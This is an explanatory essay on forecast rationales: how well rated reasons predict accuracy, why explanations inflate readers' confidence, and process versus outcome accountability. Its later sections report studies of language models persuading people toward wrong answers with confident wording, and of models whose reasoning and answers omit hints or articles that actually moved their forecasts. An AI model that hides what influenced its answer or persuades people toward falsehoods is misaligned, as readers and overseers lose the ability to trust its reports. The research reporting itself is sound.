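A correlation of 0.07 means that ratings barely predict accuracy. The forecasts with rated rationales were on average about 0.06 Brier points worse than the crowd's median, and the lowest-rated ninth were 0.10 worse. Discarding that ninth would improve the average Brier score by only about 0.005, and discarding the ninth with the lowest composite scores would improve it by about 0.015. But a reader could gain the whole 0.06 by ignoring the rationales and taking the median of the eleven preceding forecasts.

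Much of this weakness comes from luck, which no grader could remove. Suppose that, for the earlier event with a 70% chance of happening, half the forecasters say 70%, as the crowd does, and half say 90%. Those who say 90% beat the crowd by 0.08 if the event happens and trail it by 0.32 if it doesn't. Even a grader who recognised every overconfident forecaster would give ratings that correlate at only 0.15 with the accuracy of single forecasts.

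Track records are also weak predictors of how accurate a single forecast will be. In a comparison across seasons, Karvetski and colleagues found that a forecaster's accuracy in one season had a correlation of 0.70 with their average accuracy in the next, higher than any other indicator they tested. Its correlation with the accuracy of single forecasts was only 0.13, slightly below the composite's 0.16. The raters' correlation of 0.07 is poor, but it is about half of what a reader could get by using the forecaster's record.

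The correlation of 0.40 for forecasters' averages is higher partly because averaging reduces the effect of luck. Diligence may also contribute. In the full tournament data, rationale length had almost no relationship with the accuracy of single forecasts, but its correlation with forecasters' average accuracy was 0.24, presumably because people who write more also do more research. The two measures of accuracy also differ. The one for single forecasts uses only a person's first forecast on a question, while the one for forecasters includes their updates until the question resolves, so people who keep updating tend to score better. A rater who favors long, factual rationales may therefore be quite good at identifying hard-working forecasters but poor at judging which of their forecasts are accurate.

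### Why weak forecasts are easier to spot

Human ratings and the composite both predicted accuracy best among the lowest-scored rationales. The researchers sorted the rated rationales by score into nine equal groups. With human ratings, accuracy improved by 0.05 across the bottom three groups, with no detectable improvement across the middle three or the top three. With the composite, it improved by 0.13 across the bottom three groups, and by 0.03 across both the middle three and the top three.

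Arithmetic explains part of this. If the crowd says 10% and the event doesn't happen, a perfect forecast scores only 0.01 better than the crowd, while a forecast of 90% scores 0.80 worse. Good forecasts therefore have similar scores, slightly better than the crowd's, while the scores of bad forecasts vary widely, so a grader has larger differences to detect among the bad ones.

But the pattern also appeared in the 2025 data, where the researchers used ranks, which are evenly spaced. The composite was again informative mainly in the bottom third. The human ratings distinguished better forecasts from worse ones across the whole range, although they were also most informative at the bottom.

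The rest of the explanation is probably that a short text reveals a bad forecast more easily than an excellent one. One visible mistake, such as missing the deadline or misreading the question, can ruin a forecast, but a forecast without visible mistakes isn't necessarily excellent. Two competent forecasters may cite the same facts and say 60% and 75% because they weigh those facts differently, and 35 words will rarely show how much weight each fact deserved.

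A poor rationale is therefore a better reason to doubt a forecast than a good rationale is to trust one. But rejecting every forecast with a poor rationale would also exclude the judgment of Slovic's radiologist, who could only say that the shadow looked like cancer.

Screening is also less useful when the forecasts will be combined anyway. Karvetski and colleagues took the first thirty forecasts on each question and kept the ten or twenty whose rationales had the highest composite scores. This improved little on the median of all thirty, because outliers already have little effect on a median. Selecting people instead of single forecasts worked better, whether by past accuracy or by the average composite score of a person's rationales.

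### Teaching people to write better rationales

All these results are correlations, so they don't show that a forecaster who started citing past frequencies would become more accurate. The tournament allows a partial test, because its organisers randomly chose some forecasters to receive training in probability, including how to use comparison classes and avoid overconfidence. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who had the training with 199 who didn't.

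The trained newcomers wrote longer rationales, with an average of 42.5 words compared with 29.0 for the untrained group. They also used more statistical reasoning, more facts and more news and data, even after the researchers allowed for the extra length. But their forecasts were no more accurate. The trained group finished 0.12 standard deviations below the average forecaster, and the untrained group finished 0.13 below.

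This comparison uses one modest sample, and earlier work on the tournament found that training did improve accuracy. In the first of the three seasons compared here, the trained newcomers were more accurate, but the difference could have been due to chance. Most of what the training added to the rationales was not a strong sign of accuracy. Statistical reasoning has a weight of only 0.001 in the composite, and factual writing has none once the other patterns are included. Human raters valued factual writing most and length almost as much, so they would probably have rated the trained newcomers higher for forecasts that were no better.

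## Why do readers believe a forecast more when it is explained?

The tournament raters liked long, factual rationales even though length was almost unrelated to accuracy. Still, readers have a good reason to respond to an explanation, because it contains information. According to Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, in *Inference From Explanation*, someone who hears "E because C" may learn that both happened and that C caused E, and can often infer much more. Anna's list of nine tram lines, for example, should probably move her reader some way towards her 85%.

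But explanations also raise belief in ways that have little to do with the strength of the evidence.

### A better story about a less likely event

The probability that two things both happen can never be higher than the probability that one of them happens. This is the conjunction rule, and it follows from

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

A coalition government's smallest party might have a 30% chance of quitting this year. If it quits, the government has a 60% chance of falling, and otherwise a 10% chance. The government's total chance of falling is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 25%, but the chance that the party quits and the government falls is only 0.30 × 0.60 = 18%. Each uncertain step added to a scenario makes it less likely. A scenario with five steps, each with an 80% chance given the steps before it, has a 33% chance overall.

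People often judge a more detailed story to be more likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few large guesses) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. In a similar pair of questions, the averages were 0.22% for a 30% drop in American oil consumption and 0.36% for that drop together with a dramatic rise in prices.

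Each forecaster saw only one version, so, as the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, nobody could have read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion" by comparing the two. But this also means that no individual forecaster broke the conjunction rule, and it isn't obvious which group made the mistake. Perhaps the first group hadn't thought of Poland, and the second group's higher estimate was more sensible because the scenario raised a relevant possibility, as a good rationale should.

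Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is harder to explain away because participants saw both options. They told 115 students that a man had been picked at random from a health survey, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second option was chosen by 58%. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two different men, only 29% of another group made the same mistake. So the causal link between age and heart attacks accounted for much of the error. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally judge how likely the effect is given the cause, and that this higher probability raises their estimate of both happening. In the coalition example, a reader would think of the 60% and give an estimate well above 18%.

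A suggested cause seems to raise belief most when it is plausible but wouldn't have come to mind. Students read about a smuggler under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. Only 23% ranked the statement that he had killed an employee above the statement that he was a drug addict. In another group, 50% did so when the first statement added that he wanted to stop the employee from talking to the police. The effect is awkward to resist because a cause the reader hadn't considered is also the most useful thing a rationale can offer.

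The conjunction rule applies to details that narrow the event being forecast, not to details that are evidence about it. Anna's nine tram lines are evidence. "The signalling certificate will arrive in May, and the line will open in June" describes only one way for the event to happen. To get the event's total probability, a reader still has to add the probabilities of the other ways, such as the 7% chance that the government falls with the smallest party still in it.

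### Supposing that it happened

In 1977, the psychologist Lee Ross and colleagues had people read case histories of patients and explain why a patient might later do something, such as run for political office. People who had explained an event rated it as more likely, even if they knew from the start that it was hypothetical.

Derek Koehler's review of many such experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), argues that people explain a possibility by temporarily assuming it is true and checking how well it accounts for the evidence. Considering the evidence from that perspective makes them more confident in the possibility. Carroll had proposed a simpler mechanism in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), in which an event seems more likely because it has become easier to imagine. Before the 1976 American election, students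 who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than students who imagined Gerald Ford winning. This result fits both explanations, since imagining a victory also involves briefly treating it as true.

People in these experiments produced the explanations themselves, whereas the reader of a forecast only has to follow one. The effect is therefore probably strongest for the forecaster, who may become surer of an 85% forecast by writing the case for it. Readers may still be affected, because it is hard to follow an argument that the trams will be running in June without picturing them running. Tešić and Hahn describe the link between explanation and confidence as a consistent finding, and add that people more readily believe some kinds of explanation, such as simple ones. But simplicity is not a strong reason to believe a forecast about something as complicated as a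 coalition government.

One remedy is to explain more than one outcome. Hirt and Markman found that people who explained two different outcomes were less biased than people who explained one. The second outcome had to be plausible, but it didn't have to be the opposite of the first. A rationale that makes a serious case for both the June opening and an August one should therefore inflate the reader's confidence less than a one-sided rationale of the same length.

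### A taste for certainty

Research suggests that people who use forecasts are swayed by a confident manner as well as a good explanation. In a 1996 study by Frank Yates and colleagues, people who evaluated forecasters favoured those who gave extreme probabilities and stated their reasons. Dilek Önkal and colleagues later found that people accepted a forecast more readily when the explanation was long and confident.

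Readers have some reason to prefer extreme probabilities, which are the most useful when they are well calibrated. But readers can't check the calibration without the forecaster's track record, and extreme confidence was a warning sign in the tournament data.

### Arguing with a language model

Language models can cheaply produce long, confident explanations, so it matters how these affect readers. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran an online quiz with 1,242 American participants. Some answered ten two-option questions alone, while others answered them while chatting with a persuader, either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the correct or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew only that their partner's input might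 or might not be helpful. The best quiz takers and the most persuasive humans earned a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee.

| Persuader | Followed towards correct answer | Followed towards wrong answer | Accuracy when persuader argued for correct answer | Accuracy when persuader argued for wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 89% | 46% | 82% | 55% |
| Paid human | 85% | 35% | 78% | 62% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. The model was more persuasive whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one, but its lead was much larger when it argued for the wrong one.

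About a third of the questions were forecasts, such as whether the S&P 500 share index would close higher in two weeks. Since nobody knew the answers yet, the persuaders were shown how the figure had moved over the previous two weeks. The researchers counted this trend as the "correct" answer when they measured persuasion, but waited for the real outcome to measure accuracy. The trend was right for 14 of the 18 forecasting questions, so some of the persuasion meant to be truthful pushed people towards the wrong answer. The researchers also told the model to treat the outcome it thought most likely as correct, which was not necessarily the trend.

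None of this seems to have affected the comparison much. The model's overall lead in persuasion was 7.6 percentage points with the forecasts included and 7.8 without them, which implies a lead of roughly 7 points on the forecasts. But participants only picked one of two outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show how much an explanation would change someone's probability estimate, say from 55% to 75%.

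The quiz takers' confidence is more worrying than the model's lead, because chatting with the model made people much surer without making them more accurate. They got about 69% right overall, almost the same as people who worked alone, but their average confidence was 79%, compared with 67% for the other group. Accuracy barely changed because the persuaders argued for each side about equally often, so the good and bad advice roughly cancelled out.

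The model's messages were more than twice as long as the humans' (29 words against 13) and used more words such as "definitely" and "absolutely". When the researchers analysed several features together, this certainty still explained part of the model's advantage, but length no longer did. The model's lead started at 13 points and shrank by about a point per question. In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek v3, was more persuasive than the humans only when arguing for wrong answers.

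### Adding an explanation to a prediction

All of these persuaders were trying to win, and nobody received a bare answer for comparison. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) is closer to how people ordinarily read forecasts. Its 320 participants each judged twenty real cases, predicting either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw the facts of the case and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants got no explanation of the prediction, and the rest got one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

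The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy, but they did affect how often people followed the model. People relied on the model clearly more when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. They also relied on it somewhat more when they saw a persuasive explanation, although that difference could be due to chance. The extremely persuasive explanations, which contained exaggerated and manipulative language, seem to have put some people off.

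Following the model more often didn't help, even though it was right 70% of the time. Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance came on cases where the model was wrong. Without explanations, people were fairly good at noticing which predictions to ignore, and explanations seem to have weakened that ability. This analysis was exploratory, and with only forty people in each combination of task and explanation, the study could easily have missed a small benefit. But it is plausible that explanations do harm in this way. A participant who thinks a student is likely to fail might doubt the model when it predicts a pass, but that doubt is easier to dismiss if the model also gives three sensible reasons.

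### What people learn from being misled

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people stop believing an adviser that keeps getting things wrong. Participants answered thirty questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. On the first four, the researchers controlled how often the adviser argued for the correct answer. On the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant changed their answer.

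In the third experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was the one each student had earlier answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. The researchers randomly chose which students would learn the correct answer after each question. They also gave half the students a bare hint ("The correct answer is…") instead of a conversation with a language model.

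| Adviser on first four questions | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

The figures are the percentages who switched to the wrong answer. Students became far more sceptical of an assistant that had misled them if they received feedback, but without it they were no more sceptical after four wrong answers in a row. The difference between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance. Conversations were also much more persuasive than hints, at 42% against 17% overall. That gap can't be attributed to reasons alone, because in conversations the students could also ask questions and the assistant could answer their objections.

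Trust mostly started high and fell when people saw mistakes. In the fourth experiment, which used OpenAI's GPT-5 and gave everyone feedback, the model persuaded participants 83% of the time and human advisers did so 65% of the time. A good record also increased the model's influence more than it did human advisers'. On the fifth question, participants switched answers 90% of the time if the model had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. With human advisers, they switched 51% and 45% of the time.

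Readers of forecasts usually resemble the students without feedback, because they need an opinion now and the question may not resolve for a year. Even when feedback arrives, readers can learn much less about a probability from a single outcome than students can learn about a physics question from the correct answer.

Even when Marusich and colleagues told participants after every case whether they had been right, the explanations didn't improve their decisions. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a student could simply learn whether the assistant was reliable. When a model is right 70% of the time, participants have to learn which individual explanations to distrust, and twenty cases may be far too few for that.

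### When reasons help

Explanations can make both true and false advice more persuasive, but the effect can be much larger for true advice. In the first four questions of the third experiment, when the assistant explained its answer, students who had no feedback switched to it 81% of the time if it was true and 48% if it was false. With bare hints, they switched 25% of the time for true answers and 32% for false ones.

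This analysis was exploratory, and every true answer came from an assistant that had also been right on the earlier questions. The gap was small on the first question (65% against 59%) and grew afterwards, so part of it could reflect growing trust in the assistant rather than good judgment. But the students had no feedback, and the assistant's record made no difference on the fifth question, which counts against that explanation. A likelier one is that people seem to need some knowledge of their own to spot a bad argument. In the first two experiments, the fifth questions were ones the students had felt unsure about, and the assistant was no more persuasive on them when it argued for the truth. In the first experiment, where students did get feedback, their average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

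Confident people were harder to persuade whether they were right or wrong, so knowledge doesn't guarantee good judgment. And people often consult an expert or a model because they don't know much about the subject.

Readers may also notice whether an adviser is being honest, at least when the adviser is human. In the fourth experiment, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 33% when arguing for a false one. They were least successful with false answers they had rejected earlier. For the model, the figures were 78% and 63%, a gap that could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to establish that people detect a human's false arguments more easily than a model's, but a model that can argue equally fluently for either side gives readers fewer clues.

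Earlier research on explanations from AI systems is also mixed. Marusich and colleagues cite a review that found little improvement over predictions alone, and an experiment with mushroom pickers in which explanations improved decisions. Their own earlier work found that people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain the model was. That is an argument for clearly showing forecast readers the probability beside the rationale.

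Good explanations can certainly improve a forecast if their author is usually right. The quiz by Schoenegger and colleagues allows a rough calculation of how often is enough. People got 82.4% right when the model argued for the correct answer, 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one and 70.2% alone. If the model argues for the correct answer a share s of the time, listening to it pays off when

82.4s + 55.1(1 − s) > 70.2

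which means that s must be above about 55%. For the human persuaders, the threshold is 50%. This assumes that people would be equally easy to persuade at any level of reliability, and it applies only to two-option questions as hard as these. A competent forecaster should clear that bar easily, but a reader who has only the rationale can't tell whether its author does.

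## Do people forecast better when judged on their reasons or on their results?

An organisation that employs forecasters can try to make them more accurate by choosing what to hold them accountable for. Under process accountability, forecasters expect to be judged on how they reached a forecast, while under outcome accountability they expect to be judged only on how close it came. Anna would be praised for her nine comparable tram lines under process accountability, but marked down for saying 85% under outcome accountability.

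The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability almost always influences how people make decisions, but not always for the better. One reason is that accountability takes many forms. The definition in the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) includes who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. Changing any of these could change the effect.

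### The laboratory case for judging reasons

Laboratory psychologists long favoured judging people by how they reach a decision rather than by how it turns out. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found in 1996 that process accountability produced better-calibrated probability judgments than outcome accountability did. In a 1992 experiment by Simonson and Staw, process accountability made people less willing to put more resources into a failing project, although Schulz-Hardt and colleagues later failed to replicate this. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. It became a standard reference for the view that judging people by outcomes tends to have harmful side effects, while judging their process can help.

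*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes two common explanations. The first is that people who answer for results that partly depend on luck may become stressed and think rigidly, whereas people with a defensible procedure feel safe. The second is that demanding accuracy doesn't tell people how to be accurate. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared such a demand to shouting at a baseball batter to get a hit.

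But Patil and colleagues doubted that the results would carry over to real organisations. In most of the experiments, participants knew they would have to explain their procedure, but not what the evaluator considered a good one. People who can't guess what an audience wants tend to think through several sides of a question in advance. Employees usually know what their managers want to hear, so they can supply it. The experiments may also have made process participants feel more respected, because they often expected an interview about their thinking, while some outcome participants only stood to earn a bonus.

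Later experiments found narrower benefits or none. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance*, found that process accountability improved judgments in simple tasks, where each cue adds a fixed amount to the answer. It had no such advantage in complex tasks, where the effect of one cue can depend on another. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, had 144 people estimate how poisonous various bugs were from features such as leg length. One group had to explain 20 of their 250 practice judgments well enough for a stranger to reproduce them. This did not change their accuracy, and a second experiment with a simpler task had the same result. Having to explain their judgments only made people less confident.

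### A tournament that graded reasons

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) tested both kinds of accountability on Good Judgment Project forecasters in the final season of the IARPA tournament. From August 2014 to June 2015, the 1,850 forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. Everyone first took a 90-minute course on the CHAMPS KNOW checklist. The researchers randomly assigned people to answer for their accuracy, their process, or both equally. About a third worked alone and the rest worked in teams, but this made no detectable difference to the comparison.

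The process score ran from 0 to 100, and half of it came from graders, who judged how useful each rationale was and how insightfully it applied the checklist. The graders did not know who had written each rationale, and the researchers corrected for harsh and lenient graders. Karvetski and colleagues later found that these graders' judgments had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts.

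The other half of the score measured effort. Forecasters working alone earned points for making more forecasts per question, including more links in their rationales, opening more news stories and submitting more rationales as especially useful. The researchers chose these habits because they had been associated with accuracy in the previous three seasons. Forecasters knew roughly how the score worked, but not the list of habits or the formula. Because the experiment graded reasons and rewarded effort together, it can't separate their effects.

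### Results produced better forecasts than reasons

Chang and colleagues use a Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. The scores below are half of theirs, so they run from 0 to 1. Each score is for the group's average forecast, and lower is better. The last column covers the graders, who also made forecasts and could change them after reading a rationale.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often a reader updated after reading a rationale |
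|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.139 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.149 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.165 | 10.6% |

The group judged on accuracy produced the best average forecast, and the group judged on process produced the worst. The gap of 0.026 between them is too large to attribute to chance. Individual forecasters judged on process were only about 0.009 worse than those judged on accuracy, a difference barely distinguishable from chance.

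The gap between the groups can be larger than the gap between their members because people's errors partly cancel out in an average. For any set of forecasts on the same event,

error of the average forecast = average error of the forecasts − spread of the forecasts

where the errors are Brier scores and the spread is the average squared distance from the group's average. If two people say 60% and 80% and the event happens, their errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The spread is 0.01, and the error of their average forecast, 70%, is 0.09.

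The process group's average forecast was 0.026 worse, but its individual members were only 0.009 worse, so their forecasts were probably less spread out, by about 0.017. This is a rough inference, because the two comparisons weighted the forecasts differently. But it fits Chang and colleagues' worry that people held accountable for following guidelines settle into standard practice. When people think alike, their mistakes don't cancel out. Alternatively, process forecasters may have given more cautious probabilities.

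Another group was judged on neither reasons nor results, and its average forecast scored about 0.21, clearly worse than the process group's 0.165. Judging reasons may not have caused this difference, because the researchers recruited the unjudged group separately, through press coverage of the tournament, and gave its members no training or feedback. Chang and colleagues accept that the groups were poorly matched. They point out that outcome forecasters without training did as well as those with it, so the missing training probably doesn't explain the difference, but the missing feedback or the different recruits could.

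In a series of studies for his dissertation, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), Welton Chang found that holding people accountable mostly did not improve their performance on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse. Certain types of accountability did help in some settings.

### Why a long tournament could reverse the result

The accuracy gap between the groups grew over time. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* estimates that the process group's average forecast was about 0.01 worse when a question opened early in the season and about 0.03 worse by the time it closed. Individual forecasters in the two groups were equally accurate on the earliest questions, but process forecasters were about 0.02 worse on the latest ones. The growth within questions is less certain than the small standard errors suggest,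 because the researchers scored the groups every day and each day's forecast is nearly a copy of the previous day's.

Outcome forecasters received an accuracy score and their rank whenever one of their questions resolved, about three times a month. Forecasters can learn very little from a few scores. If every event has a 70% chance of happening, someone who always says 90% has a 34% chance of having a better score after three questions than someone who always says 70%. After thirty questions, roughly a season's worth, the chance is about 8%. Most people couldn't learn from their results in a laboratory session lasting an hour or two, but they have a reasonable chance over ten months.

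Laboratory tasks also usually have a best procedure that the experimenters know. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes and colleagues, people held accountable for their accuracy were less likely to follow a rule the experimenters had given them, which is a mistake if nothing better exists. But nobody has a reliable rule for predicting whether Russia will annex more territory, so forecasters may do better by dropping advice that doesn't suit the question.

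The process group also knew what its graders wanted, unlike most participants in the laboratory. Chang and colleagues tried to limit rote answers by asking graders whether a rationale was useful, and by telling forecasters to use their judgment about which guidelines to apply. In all three groups, people who reported using the checklist more were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use it, was the least accurate. Perhaps careful people both use checklists and forecast well, in which case rewarding people for using the checklist wouldn't necessarily make them more careful.

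Part of the gap may be due to missing feedback rather than to graders judging forecasters on their reasons. Process forecasters learned how their questions turned out, but they received no accuracy scores until the season ended, which may have made them less accurate. A better test would give all forecasters accuracy scores during the season and vary only what they were judged on.

The hybrid group was held accountable for both accuracy and process, and received scores for each during the season. Its members were as accurate as the outcome forecasters throughout, although the group's average forecast was slightly worse. So grading people's reasons doesn't seem to harm their forecasts much if they also see their accuracy scores and are held accountable for them.

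### What readers gained

Judging forecasters on their process rather than their outcomes made them more persuasive. Readers changed their own forecasts 106 times per 1,000 readings of a rationale from the process group, compared with 82 for the outcome group. About 85% of these changes made the reader more accurate, and the average improvement was similar whichever group wrote the rationale. Per 1,000 readings, the process group's rationales therefore led to roughly 90 better forecasts and 16 worse ones, compared with 70 better and 12 worse for the outcome group's.

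Chang and colleagues suggest that people who have to defend their thinking work harder to turn half-formed knowledge into something others can follow. Grading reasons may therefore improve what others learn from a writer more than it improves the writer's own accuracy. Readers gained, though, because they updated more often and updating usually helped, not because they gained more from each update. In the quiz run by Schoenegger and colleagues, where persuaders argued for the wrong answer about half the time, being more persuasive brought no such benefit.

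It isn't clear how much readers learned from the reasons. Some may have improved only because they revisited an outdated forecast. If a missile test hasn't happened and the deadline is a week away, almost anything that prompts a forecaster to revisit the question will lead to a lower and better forecast. No comparison group saw only a probability or a reminder, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a rationale's content from the effect of being prompted to revisit the question. Forecasters also chose which of their rationales to submit, and the process group may have chosen differently.

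Whether judging people on their reasons justifies the loss in accuracy depends on how many people read each rationale. Suppose an update improves a reader's Brier score by 0.05 on average. The extra 24 updates per 1,000 readings would then improve readers' scores by an average of 0.0012 per reading, so a rationale would need about eight readers to offset the 0.009 that its author lost. A team that shares its work widely may therefore benefit. An organisation that only wants the group's average forecast would do better to judge people on accuracy, and one that wants both could use the hybrid system, which kept most of the accuracy and most of the persuasiveness.

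### A gentle form of pressure

The results come from one tournament with one checklist, and Chang and colleagues say they had only one chance to design each system. A different checklist, or personal advice on how to apply it, might have made the process forecasters more accurate. The questions also resolved clearly and often, which favoured outcome accountability. Someone forecasting a policy's effects over twenty years would have far fewer results to learn from.

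The incentives were mild too. Process forecasters received a score once a month, so they had about ten chances in a season to learn what the graders liked, and they never saw the formula. About 20% of them dropped out, compared with 15% of the outcome forecasters, so the scores may not have motivated them strongly. Reinforcement learning rewards a language model far more often, so graders' tastes could shape the model's rationales much more than they shaped the rationales of these forecasters.

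## Does a language model's written reasoning show what moved its forecast?

Anna can't forget her friend at city hall and forecast the tram line afresh, so nobody can measure how much the friend's cheerfulness affected her forecast. Researchers can run almost the same test on a language model. They remove an article from the prompt (the text the model receives), run the model again, and compare the new probability and reasoning with the originals. They can also plant false evidence, make the model answer before it reasons, or examine the numbers inside it while it works.

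Such experiments are necessary because reading a rationale isn't enough to tell what moved the forecast. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) sorts 1,456 model rationales for football forecasts by what they mention, such as betting odds, recent form and injuries, but warns that these labels don't show what influenced the forecast. A model could write three sentences about an injured striker but base its forecast on the odds.

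*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) lists four requirements for a faithful explanation, including that the reasoning steps influence the answer and that the text discloses every critical cause. If the striker affected the forecast but the odds affected it more, a rationale that discusses the striker and omits the odds is relevant but incomplete.

### Private reasoning and the text for readers

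Many current models produce a long chain of thought, which the reader may never see, and then a shorter answer with reasons. Either text can be unfaithful to what moved the forecast.

Most studies of unfaithful reasoning plant a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as a note that a professor favours B, and check whether a model that switches to B mentions the hint. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often don't. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites later tests in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that had influenced it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Young's own tests of twelve models gave rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, but three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Models trained to reason at length do better than others but are still far from perfect, according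 to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

The answer a model writes for readers appears to reveal less than its private reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of cases, the private reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer didn't. The reverse happened in 0.5%. Both mentioned the hint in 32.4% of cases, and neither did in 11.8%. The share of cases where only the private reasoning mentioned it ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

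Young searched for keywords such as "professor", "pattern" and "source". A private text of several thousand words can easily contain "source" by chance, while a short answer to a multiple-choice question is less likely to, so length may explain part of the gap. A model that has to justify a forecast might also disclose more. Still, tests of the private reasoning probably overstate how much the rationales given to readers disclose.

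### Removing an article

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) applied several of these tests to forecasting models developed by Eternis, where some of the researchers work. The questions were open-ended, such as which court would hold a rapper's first hearing, and most prompts included a few news articles. The model wrote its reasoning, a short answer, and its estimate of the probability that the answer was right.

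For the removal test, the researchers ran the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model three times on each of 354 unchanged prompts. Then they removed one article at a time and ran the model three more times after each removal. For example, if the original runs gave 70%, 64% and 67%, and the runs without the second article gave 58%, 55% and 61%, removing that article lowered the average forecast from 67% to 58%.

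To see whether the reasoning changed too, they scored how similar two texts were by averaging the overlap in their words and the match between their sequences of characters. Then they calculated

change in reasoning = similarity among the original texts − similarity between original and altered texts

If the original texts have a similarity of 0.50 to one another and 0.42 to the texts written without the article, the change is 0.08. A result of zero or less means that removing the article changed the text no more than rerunning the same prompt would.

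Removing an article moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those, or 23%, the reasoning did not change by this measure. Across all cases, the size of the change in the forecast correlated at only 0.215 with the change in the text.

The other 77% of texts aren't necessarily faithful, because a model can reword its reasoning heavily without revealing that the missing article had affected its forecast.

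### Could chance explain the 23%?

The model chooses its words with some randomness, so its stated probability varies between runs of the same prompt. If the standard deviation between runs is s, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard deviation of

s × √(2/3) ≈ 0.82s

With s at 10 percentage points, chance alone would move the average by more than 5 points in about 54% of cases. With s at 6.6 points, it would do so in 35% of cases, the share Sarfati and colleagues found (460 of 1,303). The researchers ran the original prompts through the same procedure as the altered ones, which is good practice, but two averages of three runs can still differ by chance.

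A spread of that size is plausible, because the model often changed its answer between runs. In a separate test at a similar level of randomness, fewer than 66% of the runs on a typical question gave the most common answer. Each stated probability refers to the answer given in that run. Suppose two runs name one court at 80% and a third names another court at 35%, for an average of 65%. If the next three runs all name the first court at 80%, the average rises by 15 points, even if the missing article was irrelevant.

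When an article makes no difference, removing it should leave the text score at or below zero about half the time. So if slightly under half of the 460 movements were due to chance, they could produce all 107 silent cases (23%). The true share of chance movements may be much smaller. Removing an article also renumbers the others, which changes the text a little even if the article was irrelevant, so explaining all the silent cases would take more chance movements than that.

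The similarity score also introduces errors. One new clause, such as "without official confirmation I would go lower", could fully disclose an article's influence but barely change the score of a long text, which would make the 23% too high. Superficial rewording, however, counts as a change in reasoning, and this would make the figure too low. Noise in both measures also lowers the correlation, so the true correlation is probably stronger than 0.215.

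Running each prompt thirty times instead of three would cut the noise to about a third. The researchers could also split runs of the same prompt into two groups and count how many silent cases appear when nothing has changed. For now, the test is decent evidence that some articles influence forecasts without the reasoning showing it, but the 23% figure is too uncertain to rely on.

### Planting a false article

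The same 8B model did much better when the researchers added evidence than when they removed it. Claude Sonnet wrote one misleading article for each of 489 questions and judged whether the forecaster's reasoning cited that article.

| | Reasoning mentioned the article | Reasoning did not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast followed the article | 81.2% | 2.5% |
| Forecast resisted the article | 14.7% | 1.6% |

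A question counted as mentioning the article if any of its three runs did. Of the 1,227 individual runs that followed the article, 46 (3.7%) did not mention it.

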